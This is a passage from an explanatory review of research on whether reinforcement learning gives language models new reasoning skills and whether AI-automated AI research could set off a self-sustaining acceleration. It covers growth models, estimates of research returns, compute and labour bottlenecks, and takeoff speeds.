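The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. Two failed programs could now earn different rewards, so the group again provided a training signal. The partial score improved for about 100 steps and levelled off, but the rate of complete solutions was still well under 1 per cent. The researchers then went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps before suddenly rising to nearly 100 per cent.

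Partial credit was useful as a warm-up but not as a goal. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes all the test cases in which rejection is correct, but it is no closer to a solution. Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise grokking, but unlike in the original grokking experiments, the model also failed on its training problems until the rise.

Practice on easier puzzles could replace the warm-up, but only if the puzzles were of the right kind. After some basic puzzles, one group of models practised matching colour patterns and another practised treating the colours as binary numbers. The two kinds of puzzle were about equally difficult. The first group went on to master the target puzzles, which also depend on finding patterns, while the second group's success rate stayed low.

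Two other methods made the rise come earlier, but both had drawbacks. Reusing earlier successful solutions slowed the improvement that followed, and showing the model which test cases it had failed made training less stable. On a harder family of puzzles, even partial credit did not help, and the model produced no complete solutions.

Sun and colleagues also tested how widely a new skill applied. They trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls, which it had some success with from the start. Its success rate jumped to about 70 per cent near step 200. Afterwards it could combine skills it had practised separately, such as simulating moving containers and gravity, in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. It scored below 10 per cent on the hardest versions of the practised tasks and stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

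### New procedures from old steps

The DELTA experiments show that a model can go from no observed successes to mastery, but they don't show what the model has learned. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a task in which they could check every step. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols by fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, the ordinary method of applying one rule at a time needed more tokens than that.

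The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on easier ones. Early in training, it mostly got better at applying single rules. From about iteration 5,000, it increasingly combined several rules into one valid step, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a". These combined steps overtook single-rule steps around iteration 12,500.

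Retraining the model on its successful solutions, as in the Self-Taught Reasoner, worked faster at first but then levelled off. This method copies everything in a successful solution, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. Suppose an invalid step appears in two of four successes and nine of twelve failures. Retraining on the successes teaches the model to include the step half the time. GRPO discourages the step because it is more common among failures.

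Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result with a pretrained language model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model could find in 16 attempts valid compressed solutions that the original model rarely produced in 1,024. It also applied its shortcuts to new variables and to a type of problem that had never required them in training.

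In the rewriting task, the base model already knew the individual rules, and the length limit made the hardest problems difficult. The model had therefore learned to combine familiar steps into shorter procedures. How well this worked depended on pretraining, which had to organise the rules into sequences that reinforcement learning could compress.

### What released models gained

Models that developers have released show much less sign of new abilities. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 models before and after reinforcement learning. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and could already write long chains of reasoning before this training. Yang divided each change in accuracy into three parts: finishing an answer within the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the original model got wrong in all eight of its finished attempts.

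Suppose a model finishes half its answers and gets 60 per cent of those right, for an accuracy of 30 per cent. If training makes it finish 90 per cent, and it still gets 60 per cent of those right, accuracy rises to 54 per cent without any improvement in its reasoning. At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the finishing rate accounted for 82 per cent of the changes that Yang measured. On problems where the trained models had gained at the tighter limit, the original models scored 44 per cent at that limit and the trained models scored 68 per cent. With 64,000 tokens, the original models scored 80 per cent on the same problems.

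Where the original models had enough room, most of the gain came from being right more often. Newly solved problems, minus those that only the original model solved, added at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and just 3.5 per cent held up on further sampling or reading.

One of the 20 models was ProRL v2, a later model from the project that had reported new solutions. At its training limit, its gain on physics came from finishing more answers. This result does not refute the project's original claim, which rested on different tasks. Yang's physics problems were also mostly outside what the 20 models had practised in reinforcement learning.

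The main studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Tasks | Attempts by the base model | Length of training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Standard mathematics, programming and visual problems | Up to 1,024 | 832 steps for one programming model | Base models catch up |
| Sun and colleagues | Puzzles in an invented language | 128 | About 100 steps of warm-up, then more than 450 | From 0 to 100% |
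| Abdulsalam and colleagues | Rewriting symbols | 1,024 | More than 12,500 iterations | Success on levels where the base model had none |
| Yang | Physics and mathematics | 8 | Varies by model | At most 2.1 points from newly solved problems |

The number of attempts cannot explain the disagreement, because base models failed with 1,024 attempts in one study and caught up within that number in another. Training length alone does not explain it either. The new skill in DELTA took hundreds of steps rather than many thousands, though steps are not equivalent across studies. The kind of task seems to matter more. New solutions appeared mainly where the base model almost never succeeded, the training concentrated on one kind of problem, and something provided an initial training signal.

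*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model solved on its first try only after training. The original model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts, but the researchers concluded that sufficiently long training can also modestly improve reasoning itself.

The two sides may also be describing the same process. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites several studies in which reinforcement learning mainly changed a few decisive tokens. The base model achieved most of the gain in accuracy when it used the trained model's choices for those tokens. Suppose a solution depends on five such choices, and the base model makes each one correctly 10 per cent of the time. It would succeed once in 100,000 attempts, so it would have only a 1 per cent chance of finding the solution in 1,024 attempts. If training raises each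 probability to 90 per cent, the model succeeds 59 per cent of the time, even though the base model could already make every one of those choices.

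## When does AI's help with AI research become self-sustaining?

Whether Good's machine would set off an intelligence explosion depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose a machine takes a year to build a successor that is 10 per cent better at research. If the next improvement of the same size takes 5 per cent more work, the successor finishes it in about eleven and a half months, and progress speeds up. If it takes 20 per cent more work, the successor needs about 13 months, and progress slows even though each machine still builds a better one.

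In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on how many further fissions each fission triggers on average. If the average is 0.99, one fission leads to about 100 in total before the reaction dies out. If it is above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the speed at which a system improves as the effort that goes into improving it, divided by its resistance to improvement. Once AI supplies the effort, progress accelerates if effort grows faster than resistance. Researchers need measurable quantities to test either idea, and most have taken these from growth economics.

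### An equation for research progress

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research raises productivity. Applied to AI, it describes algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the training compute:

growth rate of *A* = θ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *L* is the amount of research labour and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they are only 41 per cent faster, perhaps because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much past progress slows further progress. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as long as the last, because researchers have already found the easier ideas.

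If β is positive, steady progress therefore requires ever more researchers. The growth rate stays constant only if *L*^λ rises as fast as *A*^β, so efficiency doubles λ/β times for every doubling of research labour. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this ratio the returns to research effort, *r*.

The equation changes when AI does the research, because labour then depends on efficiency. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, suppose that someone has built an AI that can fully replace a human researcher. Total research labour is then the number of human researchers plus the number of copies of this AI that the available chips can run. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Once the copies far outnumber the people, *L* is proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes

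growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ − β)

The threshold is at λ = β. Above it, the extra AI researchers more than make up for the increasing difficulty of the research. If λ − β is 0.1, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last. If it is −0.1, each takes 1.07 times as long. The table shows the total time in years if the first doubling takes one year:

| Doublings of efficiency | λ − β = 0.1 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.1 |
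|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 13.9 |
| 20 | 11.2 | 20 | 41.8 |
| 30 | 13.1 | 30 | 97.5 |
| Infinitely many | 14.9 | Never | Never |

In the first column, efficiency becomes infinite in just under 15 years, which is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. No real system could reach infinite efficiency, so the result means only that progress would keep accelerating until something outside the equation limited it.

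The calculation includes more copies of the AI but not better ones, which would strengthen the feedback. It assumes that methods which make an AI cheaper to train also make it cheaper to run. It also assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately, whereas Burtsev's model includes a delay.

Some writers define *r* as λ/β and others as 1 + λ − β. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but their values can otherwise differ. Only the sum determines how quickly progress accelerates. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the ratio is 1.5, the sum is 1.2, and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. With λ = 0.06 and β = 0.04, the ratio is still 1.5, but the sum is 1.02 and each doubling takes 0.99 times as long as the last. Erdil and colleagues use the ratio, while Whitfill and Wu state their condition as a sum.

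### Adding up the loops

Because AI can help research in ways other than supplying extra labour, Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition. It uses the elasticity of new improvements to existing efficiency, which is the percentage increase in a year's efficiency gain when existing efficiency is 1 per cent higher. If the gain increases by more than 1 per cent, the growth rate rises and progress accelerates.

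The total elasticity is the sum of the elasticities of all the routes by which existing efficiency affects new improvements. The elasticity of a route with several steps is the product of the elasticities of those steps. Suppose that 1 per cent more efficiency directly raises the yearly gain by 0.5 per cent, an elasticity of 0.5. The main indirect route runs through AI capability. If 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 0.6 per cent, and 1 per cent more capability raises the yearly gain by 0.7 per cent, this route adds 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The total is then 0.92, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 6 per cent longer than the last. If the second step strengthens from 0.7 to 0.9, the total becomes 1.04, and each doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the last.

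The Jones equation with AI labour is a special case. Efficiency contributes 1 − β directly and λ through labour, which rises in proportion to efficiency. The total is 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β.

Better AI can also speed up progress through economic routes. It brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these make the next AI better. Because several quantities now accumulate at once, the simple sum no longer works, but Cunningham and colleagues derive a similar condition. It divides the strength of the capability route by 1 minus the direct effect, then adds the strength of the economic routes. In the first example above, the capability route contributes 0.42 ÷ 0.5 = 0.84, which is below the threshold of 1. Suppose that 1 per cent more capability also brings in 0.3 per cent more revenue, that spending on training compute rises in proportion, and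 that 1 per cent more training compute raises capability by 0.6 per cent. This adds 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, for a total of 1.02, so two loops that would each die out alone can sustain an acceleration together.

Whether an acceleration counts as self-sustaining therefore depends on what one includes in the system. If computing power is an outside input, the acceleration has to continue without any more of it to count. But computing power is part of the loop if AI companies buy it with revenue from their AI. This wider loop is slower, since companies have to sell services and build data centres before they get the extra computing power.

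The research feedback loop needs only the abilities that help improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues point out that progress in these narrow abilities could accelerate while progress in broader ones, such as those that matter for most of the economy, did not. This could happen if AI surpassed people at optimising code, where a program can check the results, but lacked the data to reach the same level in less tidy work.

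### Why full automation is a different condition

Progress can stay below the threshold even if AI does all of the research. The equation with λ − β = −0.1 assumes that AI does practically all of the work, and progress still slows down.

Full automation could still speed up progress dramatically. Suppose that λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, that efficiency has been doubling every year, and that automation suddenly gives a laboratory 100 times as much research labour. Progress becomes 100^0.4, or 6.3, times as fast, and the next doubling takes about two months. Each later doubling takes 7 per cent longer than the one before, but the pace would fall back to one doubling a year only after about 12 years, when efficiency had risen 100-million-fold. A laboratory below the threshold could therefore change the world even as its progress slowed, provided that nothing else ran short.

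An acceleration can also sustain itself before automation is complete. Suppose that AI does a share *s* of research tasks and people do the rest, and that a given percentage increase in the work done on any task always has the same effect. Total research labour grows as *A*^*s*, and the threshold is *s* = β/λ, or 1/*r* in Erdil and colleagues' notation. If *r* is 1.25, AI has to do 80 per cent of the tasks. If *r* is 2, half is enough. If *r* is below 1, even doing all of them is not enough. This calculation favours partial automation because it assumes that more work on some tasks can always make up for too little work on others.

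Cunningham and colleagues also separate what AI can do from what it does. They call research automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. A company might still employ people for years afterwards because of regulation or slow adoption.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Since the threshold in the simplest model is *r* = 1, researchers have tried to estimate *r* from past progress in software. Erdil and colleagues' best data covered the chess program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024. They converted its playing strength into efficiency based on how much stronger the program gets when it runs on more computing power. A gain of about 99 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating system in chess, counts as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research input as the amount of testing, counted in games, that Stockfish's developers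 completed each day on their shared testing platform.

They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which gives an *r* of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is below the threshold of 1, but the data are also compatible with a true value slightly above it. A cruder method, which divides the annual growth in efficiency (55 per cent) by the annual growth in testing (23 per cent), gives 2.4. That method is valid only when both quantities grow steadily, and Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a neural network.

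The chess estimate may also measure the wrong input, because it is based on tests, which are closer to experiments than to research labour. If AI supplied many more ideas for improving a program but the capacity to test them stayed the same, the returns might be lower than 0.83.

For four other areas of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over a long period. They used the number of people publishing papers in each area as the input, and combined the data with deliberately vague prior assumptions about λ and β:

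| Area | Time for efficiency to double | Middle estimate of *r* | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

SAT solvers have the highest returns, even though they improved much more slowly than computer vision, because *r* compares progress with the growth of the field. The figures imply that the number of authors grew by about 9 per cent a year for SAT solvers and about 90 per cent for computer vision.

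Taken at face value, the estimates in the table put *r* more likely than not above 1 in all four areas. However, each estimate rests on a single rate of progress. For example, the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers combines the usual figure for hardware with a statement that better software had contributed at least as much as better hardware. The estimates also depend on whose work is counted as input. In a new field, the number of specialists may grow far faster than the number of people whose work contributes to it, so counting only the specialists lowers *r*.

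More data do not necessarily solve the problem. Erdil and colleagues also estimated an *r* of about 0.25 for the productivity of the whole American economy from 1948 to 2014. But productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that the 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. The data could not even rule out that the number of researchers had no effect.

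Two conclusions are fairly secure. The first is that β is clearly positive in the chess data, so past progress made further progress harder. Cunningham and colleagues read the research the same way, citing Erdil and colleagues and a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for Forethought. On those estimates, software progress would not accelerate with a constant number of human researchers, so any self-sustaining acceleration has to come from AI's contribution. The second conclusion is that the plausible values of *r* lie on both sides of 1. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) similarly finds the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, and attributes the uncertainty to weak data and badly specified models.

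The models could overstate AI's contribution because computing power for experiments grew alongside the number of AI researchers. Suppose that efficiency, researchers and experimental computing power all doubled every year. Counting only the researchers gives an *r* of 1. But if researchers and computing power contributed equally, doubling the researchers alone would have produced only half a doubling of efficiency. In a loop that adds AI labour but no extra chips, the relevant *r* would therefore be 0.5.

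### Can research labour replace computing power?

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. If AI multiplied research labour a thousandfold, the number of chips would stay the same at first. How much research would speed up depends on how easily better thinking can replace experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a cost-conscious firm raises its use of computing power per worker when workers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power. At σ = 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. Above 1, either can largely stand in for the other. The following table shows how much research effort grows when labour increases and computing power does not, if both matter equally at the start:

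| Increase in labour | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.6 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times | No increase |
| 100 times | 35 times | 10 times | 2.0 times | No increase |
| 1,000 times | 330 times | 32 times | 2.0 times | No increase |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. In the column for 0.5, the ceiling is twice the original effort. If computing power had a weight of only a tenth instead of half, the ceiling would be ten times the original, so research could still speed up a good deal before reaching it.

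Whitfill and Wu show how the threshold depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the condition remains λ > β. If σ is exactly 1, λ is multiplied by labour's share of the research effort, so with equal shares λ must be more than twice β. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates without limit only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion.

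To estimate σ, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering 27 combinations of company and year. They compared each company's research compute per employee with the cost of an employee relative to the cost of computing power. This gave a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which suggests that labour could replace computing power quite easily.

They then changed one assumption. A realistic experiment has to grow with the leading models, so perhaps the relevant input is the number of experiments near the size of those models. If research compute and the compute behind the largest model both increase a thousandfold, a laboratory can run no more of these experiments than before. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the result is compatible with zero, which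 would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The same history can support both results because, relative to staff, computing power became cheaper while experiments near the size of the leading models became more expensive. The experiments became more expensive because the models grew faster than computing prices fell. Companies devoted a larger share of their spending to both, as one would expect if they were replacing labour with cheaper computing power, but also if they could not do without the more expensive experiments.

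The data are too poor to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption fixes the number of large experiments at the same value for every company and year, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate by Epoch AI, in which experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 per cent. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, because the method uses only changes, but a ratio that rose or fell over the decade would distort both estimates.

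The more optimistic result is also less stable. Using only data from 2020 onward, Whitfill and Wu get a σ of 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67. With a different way of calculating the price of computing power, they get 0.89. They describe their checks as giving qualitatively similar results, but this one moves σ from above 1 to below 1, which would put a ceiling on progress. The second version's estimates stayed close to zero or below in these checks.

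Better research methods might loosen the limit. If a laboratory can learn as much from experiments a thousandth the size of its leading model as from full-sized ones, it can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu treat this advantage as fixed, but an AI that was better than people at designing small experiments, or at predicting full-size results from them, would increase it, and each chip would produce more useful results.

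Training compute may also impose a limit. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Hans Gundlach and co-authors that much of the progress in algorithms has helped mainly in large training runs. In an extreme version, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and training compute. If training compute is stuck at 10 units, raising efficiency from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising it further does nothing until training compute increases. But researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute were fixed, they or AI systems might look for methods that use it better.

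Even a loop that has crossed the threshold can therefore fall back below it. Suppose that two processes each use half of the computing power in training, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient, and making it infinitely efficient would only double the efficiency of training. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where it can check its results without much computing power, such as when making an existing model run faster, and less with new model designs, which developers can test only by training them.

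Experiments inside AI companies could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Because that would be expensive, they also suggest running the experiment with AI labour instead of people, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

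### Tasks that only people can do

People, like chips, can be a bottleneck, both in research and in the economy that pays for it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the whole economy as a network in which progress in one sector helps research in others. Better algorithms make AI workers more productive, AI workers help design better chips, and cheaper chips make it possible to run more AI workers everywhere. Higher output also pays for more research and more chips. Growth becomes explosive, meaning it keeps accelerating, if these loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

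The resulting thresholds are surprisingly low. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter account for a general audience, Davidson and colleagues report that growth would become explosive if AI did 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector. At 8 per cent, the economy's long-run growth rate would already double. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in producing ordinary goods and services, because the returns to research have diminished much less in hardware than in other sectors.

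In another simulation, AI did all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks elsewhere, and output became infinite within six years. An economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach that point.

These figures depend on the assumption that every task keeps the same weight however much AI work the economy has. If AI does 13 per cent of tasks, each doubling of the number of AI workers multiplies output by 2^0.13, an increase of about 9 per cent, and the hundredth doubling adds the same percentage as the first. The assumption is equivalent to setting σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, to 1, so no task can become a bottleneck.

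Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that such bottlenecks restrain the explosion, and Davidson and colleagues describe the effect as dampening. As AI workers become abundant, the tasks they do become cheap, and output depends increasingly on the tasks left to people. With σ = 0.5 and the same amount of human work on each remaining task, the first doubling of AI workers raises output by 7 per cent, not much less than before, but no number of further doublings can bring the total gain above 15 per cent. An economy could therefore appear to be past the threshold while AI workers are scarce, then drop below it as they multiply.

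Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important. They reply that the share of tasks AI can do will not stay at 13 per cent, and that explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. In the example with σ = 0.5, an unlimited supply of AI workers can raise output to at most twice its original level when AI does half of the tasks, 10 times when it does 90 per cent and 100 times when it does 99 per cent.

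In this example, the ceiling on output doubles each time the share of tasks left for people halves. If that share halved every year, from 50 per cent to 25, 12.5 and so on, the ceiling would double every year, which is very fast growth but at a constant rate. For the growth rate to keep rising, each halving would have to take less time than the one before, but the last tasks left for people may well be the hardest to automate.

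## Would crossing the threshold look sudden?

Self-sustaining acceleration has a sharp threshold, but a system just above it behaves almost exactly like one just below it. If AI progress changes abruptly, the cause is more likely to be something else, such as a major discovery or the automation of the last few tasks that only people could do.

### A slow start

Burtsev's model follows what happens to a small extra gain. Suppose a laboratory finds a trick that puts its AI slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The better AI speeds up later research, which adds to the lead. But the laboratory has also used up some of the easier ideas, which eats into the lead. A reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, compares the two effects:

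*R* = χ*a*/σ

Here *a* is how much a given gain in capability would raise research productivity if nothing limited the effect. χ is the share of that benefit that remains after testing, review and integration into the next system. σ is the rate at which research gets harder as capability rises (not the elasticity of substitution, which has the same symbol). The lead grows from one development cycle to the next if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if *R* is below 1.

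When *R* is close to 1, the lead grows at a yearly rate of about

*v*σ(*R* − 1) / (1 + *v*σ*R*τ)

where *v* is the speed at which capability is already rising and τ is the delay before an improvement speeds up research. The product *v*σ is how fast research gets harder over time. At *v*σ = 1 per year, research that got no help from better AI would lose 63 per cent of its productivity in a year.

If *v*σ is 1 per year, τ is half a year and *R* is 1.05, the growth rate is 0.05/1.525, or about 3 per cent a year, and the lead doubles in 21 years. If *R* is 0.95 instead, the lead shrinks by about 3 per cent a year. Nobody could use a graph of AI progress to tell these cases apart, especially since the formula describes only the extra gain, and total capability could be rising rapidly in both cases because companies are spending more.

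Faster research strengthens the amplification only up to a point, because each gain must pass through the feedback loop before it can produce another. However large *v* becomes, the growth rate cannot exceed ln(*R*)/τ. With *R* = 1.5 and a delay τ of half a year, a lead grows by at most half every six months, so it takes at least about ten months to double. The lead could grow faster only if the laboratory shortened the delay or raised *R*.

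Burtsev also simulated the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence at economically or scientifically important tasks, and on to superintelligence. The simulations place AGI halfway to the limit of the current approach to AI and superintelligence 80 per cent of the way there. Only the strength of the feedback, *a*, differs between them:

| *a* | Highest *R* | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
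|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Nobody has measured *a*, χ or σ, so these are not forecasts. But they show that feedback can bring superintelligence much sooner without crossing the threshold, and that crossing it need not look like an explosion. With *a* = 0.5, *R* stays well below 1, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than with no feedback. With *a* = 3, *R* rises above 1 early on but falls back below it well before AGI, and superintelligence still arrives 12 years after AGI. The two arrive almost together only when *R* goes far above 1.

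### Running out of ideas or chips

*R* falls in these simulations because each approach to AI offers a limited stock of ideas. In Burtsev's formula, the difficulty of research, σ, is inversely proportional to the remaining room for improvement. If σ starts at 2 and the feedback, χ*a*, stays at 5, *R* is 2.5 at the start, 1.25 when half of the room is gone, 1 at 60 per cent and 0.5 at 80 per cent. Capability keeps rising after the 60 per cent mark, but extra gains fade instead of growing.

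A new approach can restart the process. If a discovery doubles the total room for improvement when the old approach has used 80 per cent of its room, σ drops from 10 to 1.7 and *R* jumps from 0.5 to 3. AI progress could therefore come in bursts, each starting with a discovery.

A shortage of hardware can hide an acceleration in software. Suppose that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and that available computing power grows at a continuous rate of 25 per cent a year. If developers have twice the computing power AGI needs when they first build it, they must wait almost 16 years for enough to run a superintelligence. In the simulation with *a* = 3, the software would be ready about four years before the hardware.

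### Laboratories that cross together

AI companies also learn from one another, through published research, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose a gain at any of three companies leads, one cycle later, to a gain 0.7 times as large at the same company and 0.2 times as large at each of the other two. Each company alone is below the threshold. But if all three make a gain of 1, each makes a gain of 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1 in the next cycle, so the group is above the threshold. A company that measured only its own feedback would find an *R* of 0.7 and wrongly conclude that gains were dying out.

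In Burtsev's simulation, superintelligence follows AGI after 2.8 years in an open network like this and after 6.1 years when laboratories share little, even though the open network puts 20 per cent less effort into research and has a longer delay. The numbers are again assumptions, but they show that sharing between laboratories affects the threshold as well as the speed of progress.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

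The simplest growth models suggest something more dramatic, because in them any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. Toby Ord of Oxford University, who wrote Forethought's paper on intelligence explosions, points out that this depends on the choice of equation. An example is

d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*

The growth rate is log *A*, which rises as *A* does, so *A* eventually outgrows any exponential. But log *A* itself grows only exponentially, and *A* is therefore finite at every date. The table compares this with d*A*/d*t* = *A*^1.1, which does reach infinity, when both start at 2.7:

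| Time | *A* log *A* | *A*^1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 9 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 33 |
| 3 | 530 million | 150 |
| 4 | 5 × 10²³ | 930 |
| 9.05 | about 10^3,700 | Infinite |

The process that never becomes infinite stays far ahead of the one that does until the last moment. Knowing whether a model's growth becomes infinite therefore doesn't help much in predicting how sudden it would look to people living through it.

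In a continuous equation, growth like that of *A* log *A* is a rare special case. Ord argues that it becomes the normal case once the model includes generation time. If each cycle of the research feedback loop takes at least a week, only finitely many cycles can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability cannot become infinite by then, however fast the gains grow.

Growth could reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrank towards zero quickly enough. If the first trip takes a year and each later trip takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many trips fit into two years (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), and even a constant gain per trip would add up to infinity. If the trips instead take 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year and so on, the total time has no limit, so growth never reaches infinity. Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can come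 arbitrarily close to zero, since training a model or making a chip takes some minimum time.

Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up as machines replace people in the self-improvement loop, settle at a faster but steady rate, and finally level off. Suppose each trip around the loop raises capability by 20 per cent, and the time per trip falls from a year to a month. Growth then rises from 1.2-fold to 8.9-fold a year. This rise takes about nine years if each trip is 10 per cent shorter than the one before, and less than two years if each trip is half as long as the one before.

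Observers could easily misread such a climb. If capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, and the growth rate kept rising at that pace, capability would increase about 310-fold in a year without being on course to reach infinity in a finite time. Ord therefore warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion in the strict sense.

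### Steady inputs, sudden results

Progress can also look abrupt when nothing about its causes is. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days of work, and AI makes half of that work instantaneous. The project now takes 50 days, so research goes twice as fast. If a share *s* of the necessary work becomes instantaneous, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), a formula that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law:

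| Share of work AI does | Speed-up if AI is instantaneous | Speed-up if AI is ten times as fast as people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 5 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | No limit | 10 |

If AI took over another 10 per cent of the original work every year, research would take five years to double in speed. It would be five times as fast after eight years and ten times as fast after nine, and in the tenth year AI would take over the last of the work. This acceleration would happen without feedback. But it assumes that AI does its share of the work almost instantly, and that automation continues at the same pace through the hardest tasks.

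The choice of measure can have the same effect. If an AI's error rate falls from 5 per cent to zero in equal steps of one percentage point, the average number of tasks per error rises from 20 to 25, 33, 50, 100 and then infinity. Ord notes that METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete, behaves somewhat like this. It could go to infinity without the AI being more intelligent than a person.

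Economic output could jump too. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI may have little effect on the size of the economy until shortly before AI dominates it. Suppose that AI accounts for 0.1 per cent of world output and its contribution grows fivefold every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent. Total output then grows by 3, 5, 12, 44 and 145 per cent in successive years, although AI's growth rate never changes.

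### A jump or a steep slope?

Yudkowsky bases his case for a jump on the threshold itself, which he compares to that of a nuclear chain reaction. Burtsev's model has the same threshold, but it shows that the comparison can mislead, because the speed of growth also depends on the delay between one step and the next. In a bomb, one fission leads to the next in about ten billionths of a second. With a reproduction number of 1.5, the reaction doubles in about 17 billionths of a second, whereas a lead in AI research with a half-year delay takes ten months to double. An abrupt takeoff would need a reproduction number far above 1, a much shorter delay, or both.

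Yudkowsky also makes an argument that does not depend on the threshold. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he holds that progress may look smooth in hindsight to people who know which quantity to plot, even if it did not look smooth at the time. The automation example supports this, because the share of work that AI does can rise steadily while research speed, which is what people would notice, shoots up.

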